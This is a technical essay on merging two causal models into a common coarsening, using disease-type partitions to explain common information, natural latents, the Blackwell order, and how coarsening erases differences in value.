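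Suppose first that a morphism is only a function on states. Separate groups of variables must exist, but they are not part of the morphism. The hospitals then have the same two options as before: a model with type and recovery, and a single variable with all 24 states. No common coarsening reduces to both, so the hospitals' models have no pushout.

Now suppose that a morphism also records the groups. The route from M through the north hospital must then assign the same variables to each group as the route through the south hospital:

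| Shared variable | Its group through the north hospital | Its group through the south hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Type and scarring | Type |
| Recovery | Recovery | Scarring and recovery |
| Everything together | All three | All three |

The model with type and recovery is no longer a common coarsening, because the two routes put scarring in different groups. The only non-empty group that both routes can produce contains all three variables. Every common coarsening can therefore be obtained from the single variable with 24 states, which makes that variable the pushout. But a model with one variable has no causal relationships, so it is less useful than the model the hospitals had to exclude to get a pushout.

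This example gives little reason to exclude it. The groups matter because they specify how to carry out an intervention. To set the type, the north hospital must also fix the scarring, while the south hospital can leave it alone. But scarring does not affect recovery, so both interventions give the same result in the shared model.

Recording the groups doesn't guarantee a pushout either. One counterexample is the earlier system with a→b and c→d and its two abstractions, c→ad→b and a→bc→d. Both abstractions can reach a model of a→b that computes a from the group {a, d}, ignoring d, and b from the group {b, c}, ignoring c. With the same groups, both can also reach a model of c→d. A pushout would have to reduce to each of these models, so it would need one variable that determines both a and d and another that determines both b and c. These two variables would create the same cycle as before.

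## Rare overlaps and approximate common coarsenings

Two blocks merge if they share even one state, however rare. Suppose doctors discover a seventh type of the disease, which affects one patient in a thousand, while the other six types remain equally common. The surgeon groups type 7 with 5 and 6, which gives 12|34|567. The epidemiologist groups it with 4, which gives 1|23|47|56.

Type 7 links the epidemiologist's block 47 to the surgeon's block 567, which joins the two components of the overlap graph. All the blocks therefore merge, and the shared disease variable has only one value.

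If both models include recovery, at least one of them must be wrong about type 7. The surgeon's category 567 is exact only if type 7 recovers with probability 0.8, like types 5 and 6. The epidemiologist's category 47 is exact only if type 7 recovers with probability 0.3, like type 4. If the true probability is 0.8, the epidemiologist can give type 7 its own category, and the finest common coarsening becomes 1234|567. Before this correction, the models disagreed about the recovery of one patient in a thousand, but their finest common coarsening was the same as for two models with nothing in common.

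The epidemiologist could easily miss the mistake, because the average recovery rate in category 47 is 0.303 instead of 0.3. Ten patients with type 7 would usually be enough to distinguish a recovery rate of 0.3 from 0.8, but a hospital would have to treat about 10,000 patients to see that many.

Mistakes in the data can cause the same collapse. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe two systems that label the objects passing through a road intersection. One system labels an object "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. A third system learns to translate both sets of labels into a shared one from pairs of labels for the same object. In their example, the finest labelling on which the two systems always agree is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. If one system mistakes a truck for a car once in every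 thousand objects on average, a single such mistake in the data links light vehicles to heavy ones, so more data makes the collapse more likely. The chance of at least one mistake is 63% after 1,000 objects and over 99% after 5,000.

### Common information

We can measure the information that the finest common coarsening preserves by its entropy. The *entropy* of a partition is the average information, in bits, that we gain by learning which block the state is in. If the blocks have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For the partition 1234|56, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, this is 0.918 bits.

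The *Gács–Körner common information* of two variables X and Y is the highest entropy of any variable that one can compute from X alone and also from Y alone. Gács and Körner introduced it in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973). Yu and Tan prove in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) that the connected component of the overlap graph has the highest entropy of any such variable, so the common information is the entropy of the finest common coarsening.

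*Mutual information* instead measures how much learning one variable reduces the entropy of the other. With six types, the surgeon's category has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If we know the epidemiologist's category, the surgeon's is uncertain only for the third of patients in category 23, and that uncertainty is one bit. The mutual information is therefore 1.585 − 0.333 = 1.252 bits.

Common information never exceeds mutual information. As *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) explains, the two are equal only if the variables are independent within each block of the finest common coarsening. The specialists' categories are not independent within block 1234, since category 12 can occur with 23 but never with 4, so their mutual information exceeds their common information by a third of a bit.

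Two fair bits that agree 99% of the time share about 0.92 bits of mutual information. But all four combinations of values are possible, so the overlap graph is connected and the common information is zero. It would still be zero if the bits disagreed in only one case in a billion. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) makes the general point that common information depends only on which combinations have probability zero.

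| Pair of variables | Mutual information | Common information | Maximal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' categories, six types | 1.25 bits | 0.92 bits | 1 |
| Specialists' categories, with type 7 | 1.24 bits | 0 | 0.998 |
| Two fair bits that agree 99% of the time | 0.92 bits | 0 | 0.98 |

The last column is the basis of a condition that Witsenhausen proved in 1975. The *maximal correlation* of X and Y is the highest correlation between a non-constant function of X and a non-constant function of Y. For variables with finitely many values, the common information is positive exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. Karakasis and Saad report that the condition also holds if only one of the variables has finitely many values, or if the joint distribution meets a technical requirement. Two variables with a joint normal distribution have no common information unless they are perfectly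 correlated.

Two people cannot overcome rare disagreements just by watching for longer. Suppose they observe a million pairs of the bits that agree 99% of the time, but each person sees only their own bit from each pair and reduces those bits to a single fair yes-or-no decision. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013) describes Witsenhausen's result that the probability of the two decisions agreeing can approach 1 only if the maximal correlation is 1. Repeating the observation does not raise the maximal correlation. For two fair bits, it equals their ordinary correlation, as *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2016) notes. That correlation is 0.98 here, so no method gets the two people to agree more than 99% of the time. They can reach 99% by using their first bit and ignoring the rest. If each goes with the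 majority of their million bits, they agree only about 94% of the time.

Maximal correlation is easy to compute and changes only slightly when a rare overlap appears. It is the second-largest singular value of a matrix with one row for each of the surgeon's categories, one column for each of the epidemiologist's, and entries P(a, b)/√(P(a)P(b)). The largest singular value is always 1, and the finest common coarsening has as many blocks as there are singular values equal to 1. With six types, the singular values are 1, 1 and 0.71. Adding type 7 changes them to 1, 0.998 and 0.71, which indicates that the overlap graph almost has two components.

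Two models can have a maximal correlation of 1 and still have very little in common. If both give a disease that affects one patient in a thousand its own category, and their other categories are unrelated, their maximal correlation is 1 but their common information is only 0.011 bits.

### Ignoring rare overlaps

The obvious repair is to ignore type 7. We can do this systematically by weighting each link in the overlap graph by the probability of the states that create it. We then choose two blocks to keep apart and find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects them. This set is called a *minimum cut*, and standard network-flow algorithms find it quickly.

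The weight of the minimum cut is the least probability we must set aside to keep the two blocks apart, because a link disappears only when we set aside all of its states. It is also the lowest rate at which the two specialists can disagree when each sorts their categories into the same two groups, with the two chosen blocks in different groups. They disagree about exactly those patients whose links run from one group to the other.

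The result depends on which blocks we choose:

| Blocks to keep apart | States to set aside | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's 12 and surgeon's 567 | Type 7 | 0.001 |
| Surgeon's 12 and surgeon's 34 | Type 2 or type 3 | 0.1665 |

Excluding type 7 restores the partition 1234|56. Keeping the surgeon's 12 and 34 separate requires excluding one patient in six, and nothing in the graph favors excluding type 2 over type 3.

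Someone has to decide which blocks are worth keeping apart, because the minimum cut over the whole graph often just isolates something rare. If type 1 affected only one patient in two thousand, this cut would separate type 1 and leave everything else merged. With three or more blocks to keep apart from one another, finding the minimum cut is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

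Karakasis and Saad describe a related proposal by Salamatian and colleagues, which measures disagreement in bits. One person computes a label from X, and the label counts as shared if its remaining entropy given Y is at most some tolerance δ. Suppose the surgeon's label records whether the patient is in 567. The epidemiologist can work it out except in category 47, so the remaining entropy is about 0.009 bits. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the specialists keep this label, which carries 0.92 bits. With a tolerance of 0.005 bits they would lose it, and the method does not determine which tolerance is right.

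Both repairs also rely on how often the states occur naturally, but exactness concerns interventions. A researcher can infect animals with type 7 however rare it is in nature. Type 7 may also not be rare in another country, and the minimum cut there could have a different weight or run through different links.

### Accepting small errors

We can allow a small error in every prediction instead of ignoring some states. Suppose A and B are only approximately exact, meaning that replacing a state with another from the same block of either model changes the probability of any event that model describes by at most e.

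Let s₀, s₁, …, sₖ be a chain in which each state shares an A-block or a B-block with the next, and let E be an event that both models describe. By the triangle inequality,

|P(E | do(s₀)) − P(E | do(sₖ))| ≤ Σ |P(E | do(sᵢ₋₁)) − P(E | do(sᵢ))| ≤ ke.

The error is therefore at most e times the length of the shortest chain between the two states. If an effect has several causes, we change them one at a time and add the lengths of their chains. A shared model that predicts the midpoint of the possible values is wrong by at most half the resulting bound.

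Types 1 and 4 are three steps apart. If recovery rates within each specialist's categories can differ by up to 0.01, the rates for types 1 and 4 can differ by up to 0.03, as they do if the four types recover at rates of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. This difference is small, but longer chains can make the bound useless. In the earlier example of a thousand states in a row, each model merges only neighbouring pairs. If the recovery rate is 0 in the first state and rises by 0.001 with each state, either model can predict every recovery rate to within 0.0005. But the finest common coarsening has a single block with recovery rates from 0 to 0.999, so any single rate the shared model predicts is wrong by about 0.5 for at least one state.

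This approach doesn't help with type 7. If type 7 recovers with probability 0.8, four of the five steps from type 1 to type 5 have no error, but the step from type 4 to type 7 has an error of 0.5. The errors sum to 0.5, which is exactly the difference between types 1 and 5.

The chain bound needs a limit on the error for every state, because the chain passes through type 7 however few patients have it. Averaging the error over patients would account for how rare type 7 is, but average errors don't obey the bound. The epidemiologist's predictions for recovery are wrong by only 0.001 on average, while the single shared block would predict a recovery rate of 0.467 for everyone, with an average error of 0.22.

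Rischel and Weichwald showed that when a model is simplified in stages, from M to M′ and then from M′ to M″, how the errors add up depends on how one measures them. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification ignores the effect of one air conditioner, and the second ignores the effect of the other. They first measured error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For one setting of the air conditioners, the two stages had errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the error from M to M″ was 1.52. They also proved that the divergence from M to M″ can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence at each stage is arbitrarily small.

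They therefore used the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If a fair coin decides which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from, the distance between the distributions is the square root of the mutual information between the coin and the outcome. The error of an abstraction is the largest distance, over all coarse interventions, between the coarse model's predictions and the fine model's. With this measure, the error from M to M″ is at most the sum of the errors of the two stages. In the example, the stages have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the error from M to M″ is 0.37.

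This result and the chain bound both use the triangle inequality, but Rischel and Weichwald add up errors from one level of detail to the next, while the chain bound adds up errors between states on the same level. Bounding the error of a shared model requires both. Its error is at most the error from the fine model to A plus the error from A to the shared model, and the second term can grow with the length of the chains. So the finest common coarsening of A and B is not guaranteed to be close to the fine model, even if A and B are each very close to it.

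### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study the problem without requiring perfect agreement. They ask when one agent's concepts are sure to translate into another's, such as between people from different cultures or between a human and an AI. Each agent explains its observations with *latents*, variables it does not observe directly.

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents to explain them. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions on a latent Λ:

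- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, which one can work out from any reasonably large portion of the gas. Given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant portions are independent.

A redundant latent is one that can be computed from either observation, which is the same requirement that Gács and Körner use. By the theorem, if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. If some value of Λ left two values of Λ′ possible, X₁ could give one and X₂ the other, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value of Λ. But both must give the same value of Λ′, so this is impossible.

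If Alice has a natural latent and Bob's latent mediates between the same observations, Bob's latent determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in their labels.

The theorem also has an approximate form. Let the mediation error be the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and let the redundancy errors be the entropies of Λ′ given X₁ and given X₂. Then

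H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* contains a short proof of this kind. The entropy of Λ′ given Λ is at most the mutual information between X₁ and Λ′ given Λ, plus H(Λ′ | X₁). That mutual information is in turn at most the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ given Λ, plus H(Λ′ | X₂).

In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails was more common. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median. Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error twice and conclude that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so using the two errors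 separately gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits.

Unlike common information, these errors change gradually. For the two bits that agree 99% of the time, the first bit can serve as the latent. It mediates exactly, since knowing it leaves no uncertainty about the first bit. Knowing the second bit leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the first. So any latent that fully explains why the two bits agree must determine the first bit to within 0.08 bits, even though the two bits have no common information. If they agreed only 75% of the time, the bound would be 0.81 bits, which guarantees very little about a variable with one bit of entropy.

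The specialists' distinction between 567 and the other types also survives. The epidemiologist's category leaves only 0.009 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient is in 567, so any latent that makes the surgeon's and epidemiologist's categories independent determines this to within 0.009 bits. But the distinction is not a natural latent, even approximately, because it doesn't explain the dependence between the categories within 1234 and so leaves the same third of a bit unexplained as before.

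An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block of their finest common coarsening, which is when their common information equals their mutual information. Many pairs of variables don't meet this condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice then has no guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each mediates exactly. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone to be guaranteed to follow from Bob's, so it must be redundant. If it isn't, Bob could use some latent that doesn't determine hers. The latent he actually uses may still determine hers, but she can't infer this from the fact that they make the same predictions.

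Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker, *stochastic* form of redundancy, in which neither observation has to determine the latent, but once we know one, the other adds no information about it. When they posted *Natural Latents* online, they announced a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies an approximate deterministic one, which would have made the weaker form unnecessary. They have since withdrawn this result, writing that the proof had "a fatal flaw" and that the problem was still open. The theorems above don't depend on that proof.

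In the comments on the post, Wentworth also acknowledged that the theorems can fail if Alice's and Bob's predictions agree only approximately, though another version of the theory avoids this problem. The limitation is serious for the surgeon and the epidemiologist, because their models could easily assign slightly different probabilities to the same observations.

Natural latents have the same weakness as ignoring rare overlaps, because their errors are averaged over a probability distribution. A latent can translate almost perfectly on average and still be wrong about type 7 every time. The conditions also do not involve interventions, so they can establish that Alice's variable corresponds to Bob's, but not that setting it has a definite effect.

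### Random abstraction maps

The last approach is to let the abstraction map be random, so that each specialist draws a shared label with probabilities that depend on their own category. This randomness is used to go from fine to coarse, whereas the projected abstractions of Xia and Bareinboim use randomness to turn a coarse intervention into a fine one.

Making the label random doesn't help with two partitions. If the surgeon's label and the epidemiologist's must have the same distribution for each disease type, then that distribution is the same for any two types that share a category, and so for all types linked by a chain of shared categories. With type 7 included, the label has the same distribution for all seven types and gives no information about the disease. Yu and Tan use the same reasoning to prove a theorem of Ahlswede and Körner, which implies that a random label of this kind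 can't carry more information than the common information.

Random maps do matter if the specialists' own observations are noisy. A *channel* lists the probability of each observation in each state. One channel is above another in the *Blackwell order* if someone who sees only its output can reproduce the other channel by randomising. For example, a test that is right 90% of the time is above one that is right 80% of the time, because randomly flipping some of the first test's results can reproduce the second. David Blackwell proved that one channel is above another exactly when it is at least as useful for every decision that depends on the state.

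In the Blackwell order, a common coarsening is a channel that can be reproduced from either of the given channels. The two reproductions need to match only in their probabilities. Suppose two tests for a disease are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They are equivalent in the Blackwell order, so their best common coarsening is a test that is right 90% of the time. But the two tests disagree about 18% of patients, and their common information is zero. The specialists using them would agree on how reliable the tests are, but not always on which patients have the disease.

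There may not even be a best common coarsening. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, show that one always exists if there are only two states, but not if there are three or more. Their counterexample has these two channels, each with three possible observations:

| State | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
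| 3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |

Their proof is geometric, but we can check the result by counting. Someone with the first channel can answer "yes" after the second observation, toss a fair coin to choose the answer after the first, and answer "no" after the third. The probability of "yes" is then 5/6 in state 1 and 1/3 in each of the others. Someone with the second channel gets the same probabilities by answering "yes" after the first observation and tossing a fair coin after the second. This yes-or-no report is therefore a common coarsening. By symmetry, a similar report favours state 2 and another favours state 3.

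Two specialists with these channels could share a test that favours any one of the three states, but no shared test can reproduce all three reports. To see why, let the states be equally likely. A "yes" in the report that favours state 1 then has probability 1/2 and changes the probabilities of the states to 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. These probabilities are at a corner of the region that observations from a common coarsening can reach, so no mixture of other observations produces them. A common coarsening that reproduced this report would therefore need observations that lead to exactly these probabilities and occur at least half the time. The reports that favour states 2 and 3 would each need different observations that also occur at least half the time. The total probability would then be at least 3/2, which is impossible.

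## Which value distinctions are erased

The surgeon separates types 1 and 2 from types 3 and 4 because the first pair leaves scars with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. The shared partition, 1234|56, puts all four types in one block. A surgeon who wants to prevent scars can still use it to avoid types 5 and 6, but not to choose type 1 over type 4.

### When a coarser model can express a value

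A *utility function* gives each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. A coarser model can express the function if the coarse state alone determines the number. This is possible exactly when the function is constant on every block, because each block can then take the value its states share. If two states in a block have different values, no single number for the block is right for both.

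Probability theorists call such a function *measurable* with respect to the partition. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) apply the same word to policies (rules for choosing actions) that depend on a state only through its block.

If a chain of overlapping blocks from A and B joins two states, every common coarsening, exact or not, puts them in one block. Any utility function that a common coarsening can express therefore gives the two states the same value. Any difference in their value, however large, is *necessarily erased*.

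The finest common coarsening can express a utility function exactly when both A and B can, and the same holds for answering yes-or-no questions.

Adding the two models' values together doesn't get around this. Suppose A can express f, B can express g, and the shared model can express their sum, h. Since A can express both h and f, it can also express g = h − f. Both models can then express g, so the shared model can too. The same reasoning applies to f, so the shared model can express the sum only if it can express f and g separately.

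### What the scars cost

Suppose each case of scarring lowers utility by 10 units and the surgeon cares about nothing else. The expected utility is then −1 for category 12, −5 for category 34 and −9 for category 56.

Each category has a third of the patients, so the average utility is −5 and the variance is (16 + 0 + 16)/3 = 10.67. In the shared model, block 1234 has an average of −3, and every type in it differs from that average by 2, so the variance within the block is 4. This block contains two thirds of the patients, and types 5 and 6 have the same utility, so the shared model loses 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, a quarter of the total variance.

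For any utility function U, the lost variance is

Σ P(b) Var(U | b),

where the sum runs over the shared blocks b. The variance that remains is the variance of the block averages.

We can also measure the loss by the worst case. Suppose a laboratory needs a live strain for a vaccine trial and orders one by its shared category, 1234. If it receives type 3 when type 1 would have served equally well, the result is 4 units worse than it could have been. The general formula for this worst-case shortfall is the largest value, over all blocks b, of

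max U(s) − min U(s), for states s in b.

The shortfall is smaller if the choice is between an unknown type from 1234 and an alternative of known value. Valuing the block at −3, the midpoint of −1 and −5, limits the mistake to 2 units.

The table compares the surgeon's value with two others, each worth 10 units per case:

| Value | Expected utility of types 1 to 6 | Total variance | Variance lost | Worst-case shortfall |
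|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8, 8 | 5.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoiding scars | −1, −1, −5, −5, −9, −9 | 10.67 | 2.67 (25%) | 4 |
| Avoiding contagion | −2, −6, −6, −4, −7, −7 | 3.22 | 1.83 (57%) | 4 |

If the epidemiologist sorts the types as 1|23|45|6, the only shared block contains all six types. This coarsening discards all 10.67 units of the surgeon's variance, and the worst-case shortfall is 8. The best single estimate for every patient is −5.

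The two measures can disagree because only the variance depends on how common each state is. Suppose every patient in block 1234 had a utility of −3, except for one in a thousand with a rare variant and a utility of −23. The lost variance would be only 0.40, much less than for scars, but the worst-case shortfall would be 20. A small shortfall does limit the lost variance, because values within a range r have a variance of at most r²/4. The lost variance is therefore at most a quarter of the square of the shortfall.

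Lost variance is the better guide when patients arrive in the usual proportions, but the shortfall matters more when someone chooses the type. A block's average also depends on the proportions. Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstractions would give block 1234 the value −3, but in a region where category 34 is three times as common as category 12, the correct average would be −4.

### Repeated decisions

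Losses can accumulate when someone makes many decisions with the same coarse model. Kandemir and Çelikok consider an agent that makes H decisions in a row, each with a reward between 0 and 1. They bound the value that the agent can lose by treating each block as a single state:

Hη_R + ½H²η_P.

Here η_R is the largest difference in reward between two states in the same block when the agent takes the same action in both, and η_P is the largest such difference in the probabilities of moving to each block. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

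If the grouping is strongly lumpable for every action, η_P is zero, but η_R can still be positive. An agent whose model predicts perfectly can therefore incur a loss proportional to the number of decisions. Kandemir and Çelikok call a grouping exact only if both quantities are zero, a stricter requirement than exactness for causal predictions.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bounds the loss for an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ at each step. If the agent merges states whose optimal values differ by at most ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in total value. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total value can't exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05.

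*Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) separates two sources of loss: giving a whole block one value, and having to follow the same policy throughout the block. The first can occur without the second. If the same treatment is best for types 1 to 4, a doctor who knows only that a patient is in block "1234" will misjudge the outlook of individual patients but still treat them all correctly.

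### Values that survive

Coarsening preserves the value of recovery because both models record recovery in the same way, and the probability of any effect they record identically depends only on the shared block. It also preserves the value of any utility function that depends only on such effects.

A value can fail this test even if it is partly about a shared effect. For example, someone might want patients to recover without scars, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for types 1 and 2, but 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for types 3 and 4. The models must also divide the effect in the same way. When the specialists used different cut-offs for partial recovery, even a preference for full recovery over none was lost.

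*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a more hopeful account of changing models, including *ontological crises*, in which the things an agent values turn out not to exist in a better model of the world. People can keep valuing tables and chairs when physics changes because they never defined these values in terms of particles. Defining a value at a high level helps less when two high-level models cross-cut. The surgeon's value is already about scars rather than cells, but the shared model still can't express it.

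### Outcomes, routes and separate control

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks constructive abstraction into dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. Each can remove something a person cares about, so merging states is only one way to lose a value.

| Operation | What it can remove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merging values | A difference between outcomes | Types 1 and 4, with different risks of scars |
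| Dropping variables | A difference between causal routes to one outcome | Killing someone or letting them die |
| Merging variables | The ability to change one thing without another | Treating scars without affecting recovery |

The measurability test detects the loss of an outcome but can miss the loss of a route or an action, because a utility function on states may not include routes or actions.

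#### Causal routes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in a bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. A model that contains only the man's behaviour and the child's death is the same in both cases, since the child dies if the man acts as he did and lives if he acts otherwise. To separate killing from letting die, the model must also include how the child came to be under the water, with an arrow to it from Smith's behaviour but not from Jones's.

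If we instead labelled the behaviours "killing" and "letting die" and gave them different utilities, we could not check the labels within the smaller model, because it omits the events that make one case a killing.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give an example in which such an omission changes the verdict. A man dies of a heart attack, and a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body a millisecond later. In a model with only the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, the man dies if either event happens. This model correctly predicts the effect of preventing either event or both. But the two events have identical roles in it, so no definition of causation that relies on the model alone could count the heart attack as a cause without also counting the cannonball.

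Beckers and colleagues add two variables, one for whether the man died of the heart attack and one for whether the cannonball killed him. The cannonball can kill him only if his heart is still beating. They then hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. If one of two models lacks the added variables, a shared model must omit them too, which removes the reason for this verdict.

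A causal model's arrows alone may not be enough to capture some value distinctions. The encyclopedia notes that most modern accounts of causation would count a failure to water a plant as a cause of its death, so these accounts don't separate doing from allowing. Beckers and colleagues also compare a man who decides not to give a friend some golf clubs with a diner who decides not to tip a waiter. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities, but many Americans would say that only the waiter was harmed. They explain this with a *default utility*, the utility a person is entitled to expect. A causal model doesn't contain this default, so coarsening the model can't remove it.

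*Counterfactual harm* (2022) instead measures the effect of an action along selected causal paths. In one of its examples, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would have robbed him if Alice had not, so Bob loses the clubs either way. To find the harm Alice did, the analysis ignores the effect of her action on Eve, which requires a model with a separate variable for Eve's action. Beckers and colleagues object that letting modellers choose the paths gives them a great deal of freedom to choose the verdict.

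#### Separate control

The two hospitals' single variable with 24 states passes the measurability test for every utility function. Someone using it could rank every combination of type, scarring and recovery, but could not predict the result of treating scars alone. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* describes such an action as a partial intervention on the merged variable. Beckers and Halpern similarly criticize exact transformations because a separately chosen map between interventions can hide essential differences in what people can do at the two levels.

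Leaving an option out of a model can also change a moral verdict. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, suffers a minor injury. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely, so if that was the car's only other option, the car harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him. Bob believes he could have avoided any injury if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes this option, the car strictly harmed him.

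Modelers sometimes remove separate control deliberately. In their definition of harm, Beckers and colleagues combine all parts of an outcome into one variable because they don't want to consider how one part affects another.

### Translating one model into another

We could translate a value directly from one model to the other instead of expressing it in a shared model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes this for an agent that replaces its model of the world. The agent has a utility function over the old model's states and needs one over the new model's states.

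De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensory signal. The translation has three steps:

1. Choose a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and another map that goes from old states to new ones.
2. Adjust both maps so that either model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. To simulate an action, translate the state into the other model, predict the result there, and translate it back. The predicted sensory signals should also match. The method measures all the mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for maps that minimise their sum.
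3. Give each new state the expected utility of the old states to which φ sends it.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The best map from ten runs of the search matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It maps the new middle position to the old second and third with a probability of about one half each. As one would expect, the right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position has a utility of 0.

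If one old state splits into several new ones, each inherits the old state's utility. If several old states merge into one, the new state gets a weighted average of their utilities. For example, if the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the new fourth position would have a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5.

We can apply the same idea to the surgeon's dislike of scars. Suppose we know how common the types are and use their proportions to translate the surgeon's categories into the epidemiologist's:

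| Epidemiologist's category | Matching surgeon's categories | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −1 |
| 23 | 12 and 34, equally often | −3 |
| 4 | 34 | −5 |
| 56 | 56 | −9 |

This translation separates types 1 and 4, which no common coarsening can do. It loses variance only in category 23, where the loss is 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, or one eighth of the original variance instead of a quarter. The epidemiologist can use the resulting value, but the surgeon can't express it, because the surgeon's category 12 contains both type 1, now valued at −1, and type 2, now valued at −3. The worst-case shortfall is still 4, because types 2 and 3 remain together.

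The proportions in this translation come from the six-type model. De Blanc's method has to find the match from the structure of the two models, which must have the same sensory signals. Recovery is the only outcome that both specialists record, and it has the same probability in categories 12 and 34. These categories are also equally common, so swapping them would not change the quality of the fit. The method could just as well value category 1 at −5 and category 4 at −1, depending on where the search starts.

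Where states merge, the method averages their values. It can recover the other erased distinctions only with outside information about which categories correspond. The guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell prove for natural latents doesn't help, because the epidemiologist's category does not always determine whether a patient belongs in 12 or 34. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models.

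### Features that come in degrees

A partition records only whether two states are in the same block. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead use concepts that can apply to a situation to different degrees. They want to infer what people value from how they rate an AI system's behaviour, even if they sometimes misunderstand what it did.

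Each course of events is described by the strengths of several features. Its value is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the person cares about the feature. The person's rating uses the same weights but applies them to the strengths the person believes are present.

In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
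|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only the weights −2, 2, 1 and −1 fit all four ratings, even though no story has just one feature. We can use these weights to predict Alice's opinion of a story with any other mixture of the features. If we knew only that the four stories belonged to different blocks, we couldn't use their ratings to predict her opinion of a fifth.

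The inference fails if some change in the weights would alter the true values without altering any rating. Lang and Forré write the set of such differences in value, which they call the *ambiguity*, as

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

V contains the weights we consider possible, and ker E contains the changes in weights that affect no rating. Λ maps weights to true values. If the ambiguity is zero, the ratings determine the values completely.

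A *linear ontology translation* is a single linear map that turns the feature strengths in one model into those in another, for every possible course of events. If the map also translates the person's beliefs correctly, the first model can represent every value and every set of ratings that the second can.

Partitions are a special case, in which each state has a strength of 1 for its own block and 0 for every other block. A linear translation from one partition to another exists exactly when the first is finer than the second. Neither the surgeon's partition nor the epidemiologist's is finer than the other, so there is no linear translation in either direction.

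Graded features can preserve value distinctions if both models use them from the start. Suppose the surgeon scores recovery as 0, 1 or 2, and the epidemiologist scores it as 0, 50 or 100. Multiplying the surgeon's score by 50 gives the epidemiologist's score and keeps partial recovery distinct. But once the specialists have reduced their scores to yes-or-no records using different cut-offs, no linear map between those records can restore the original scale.

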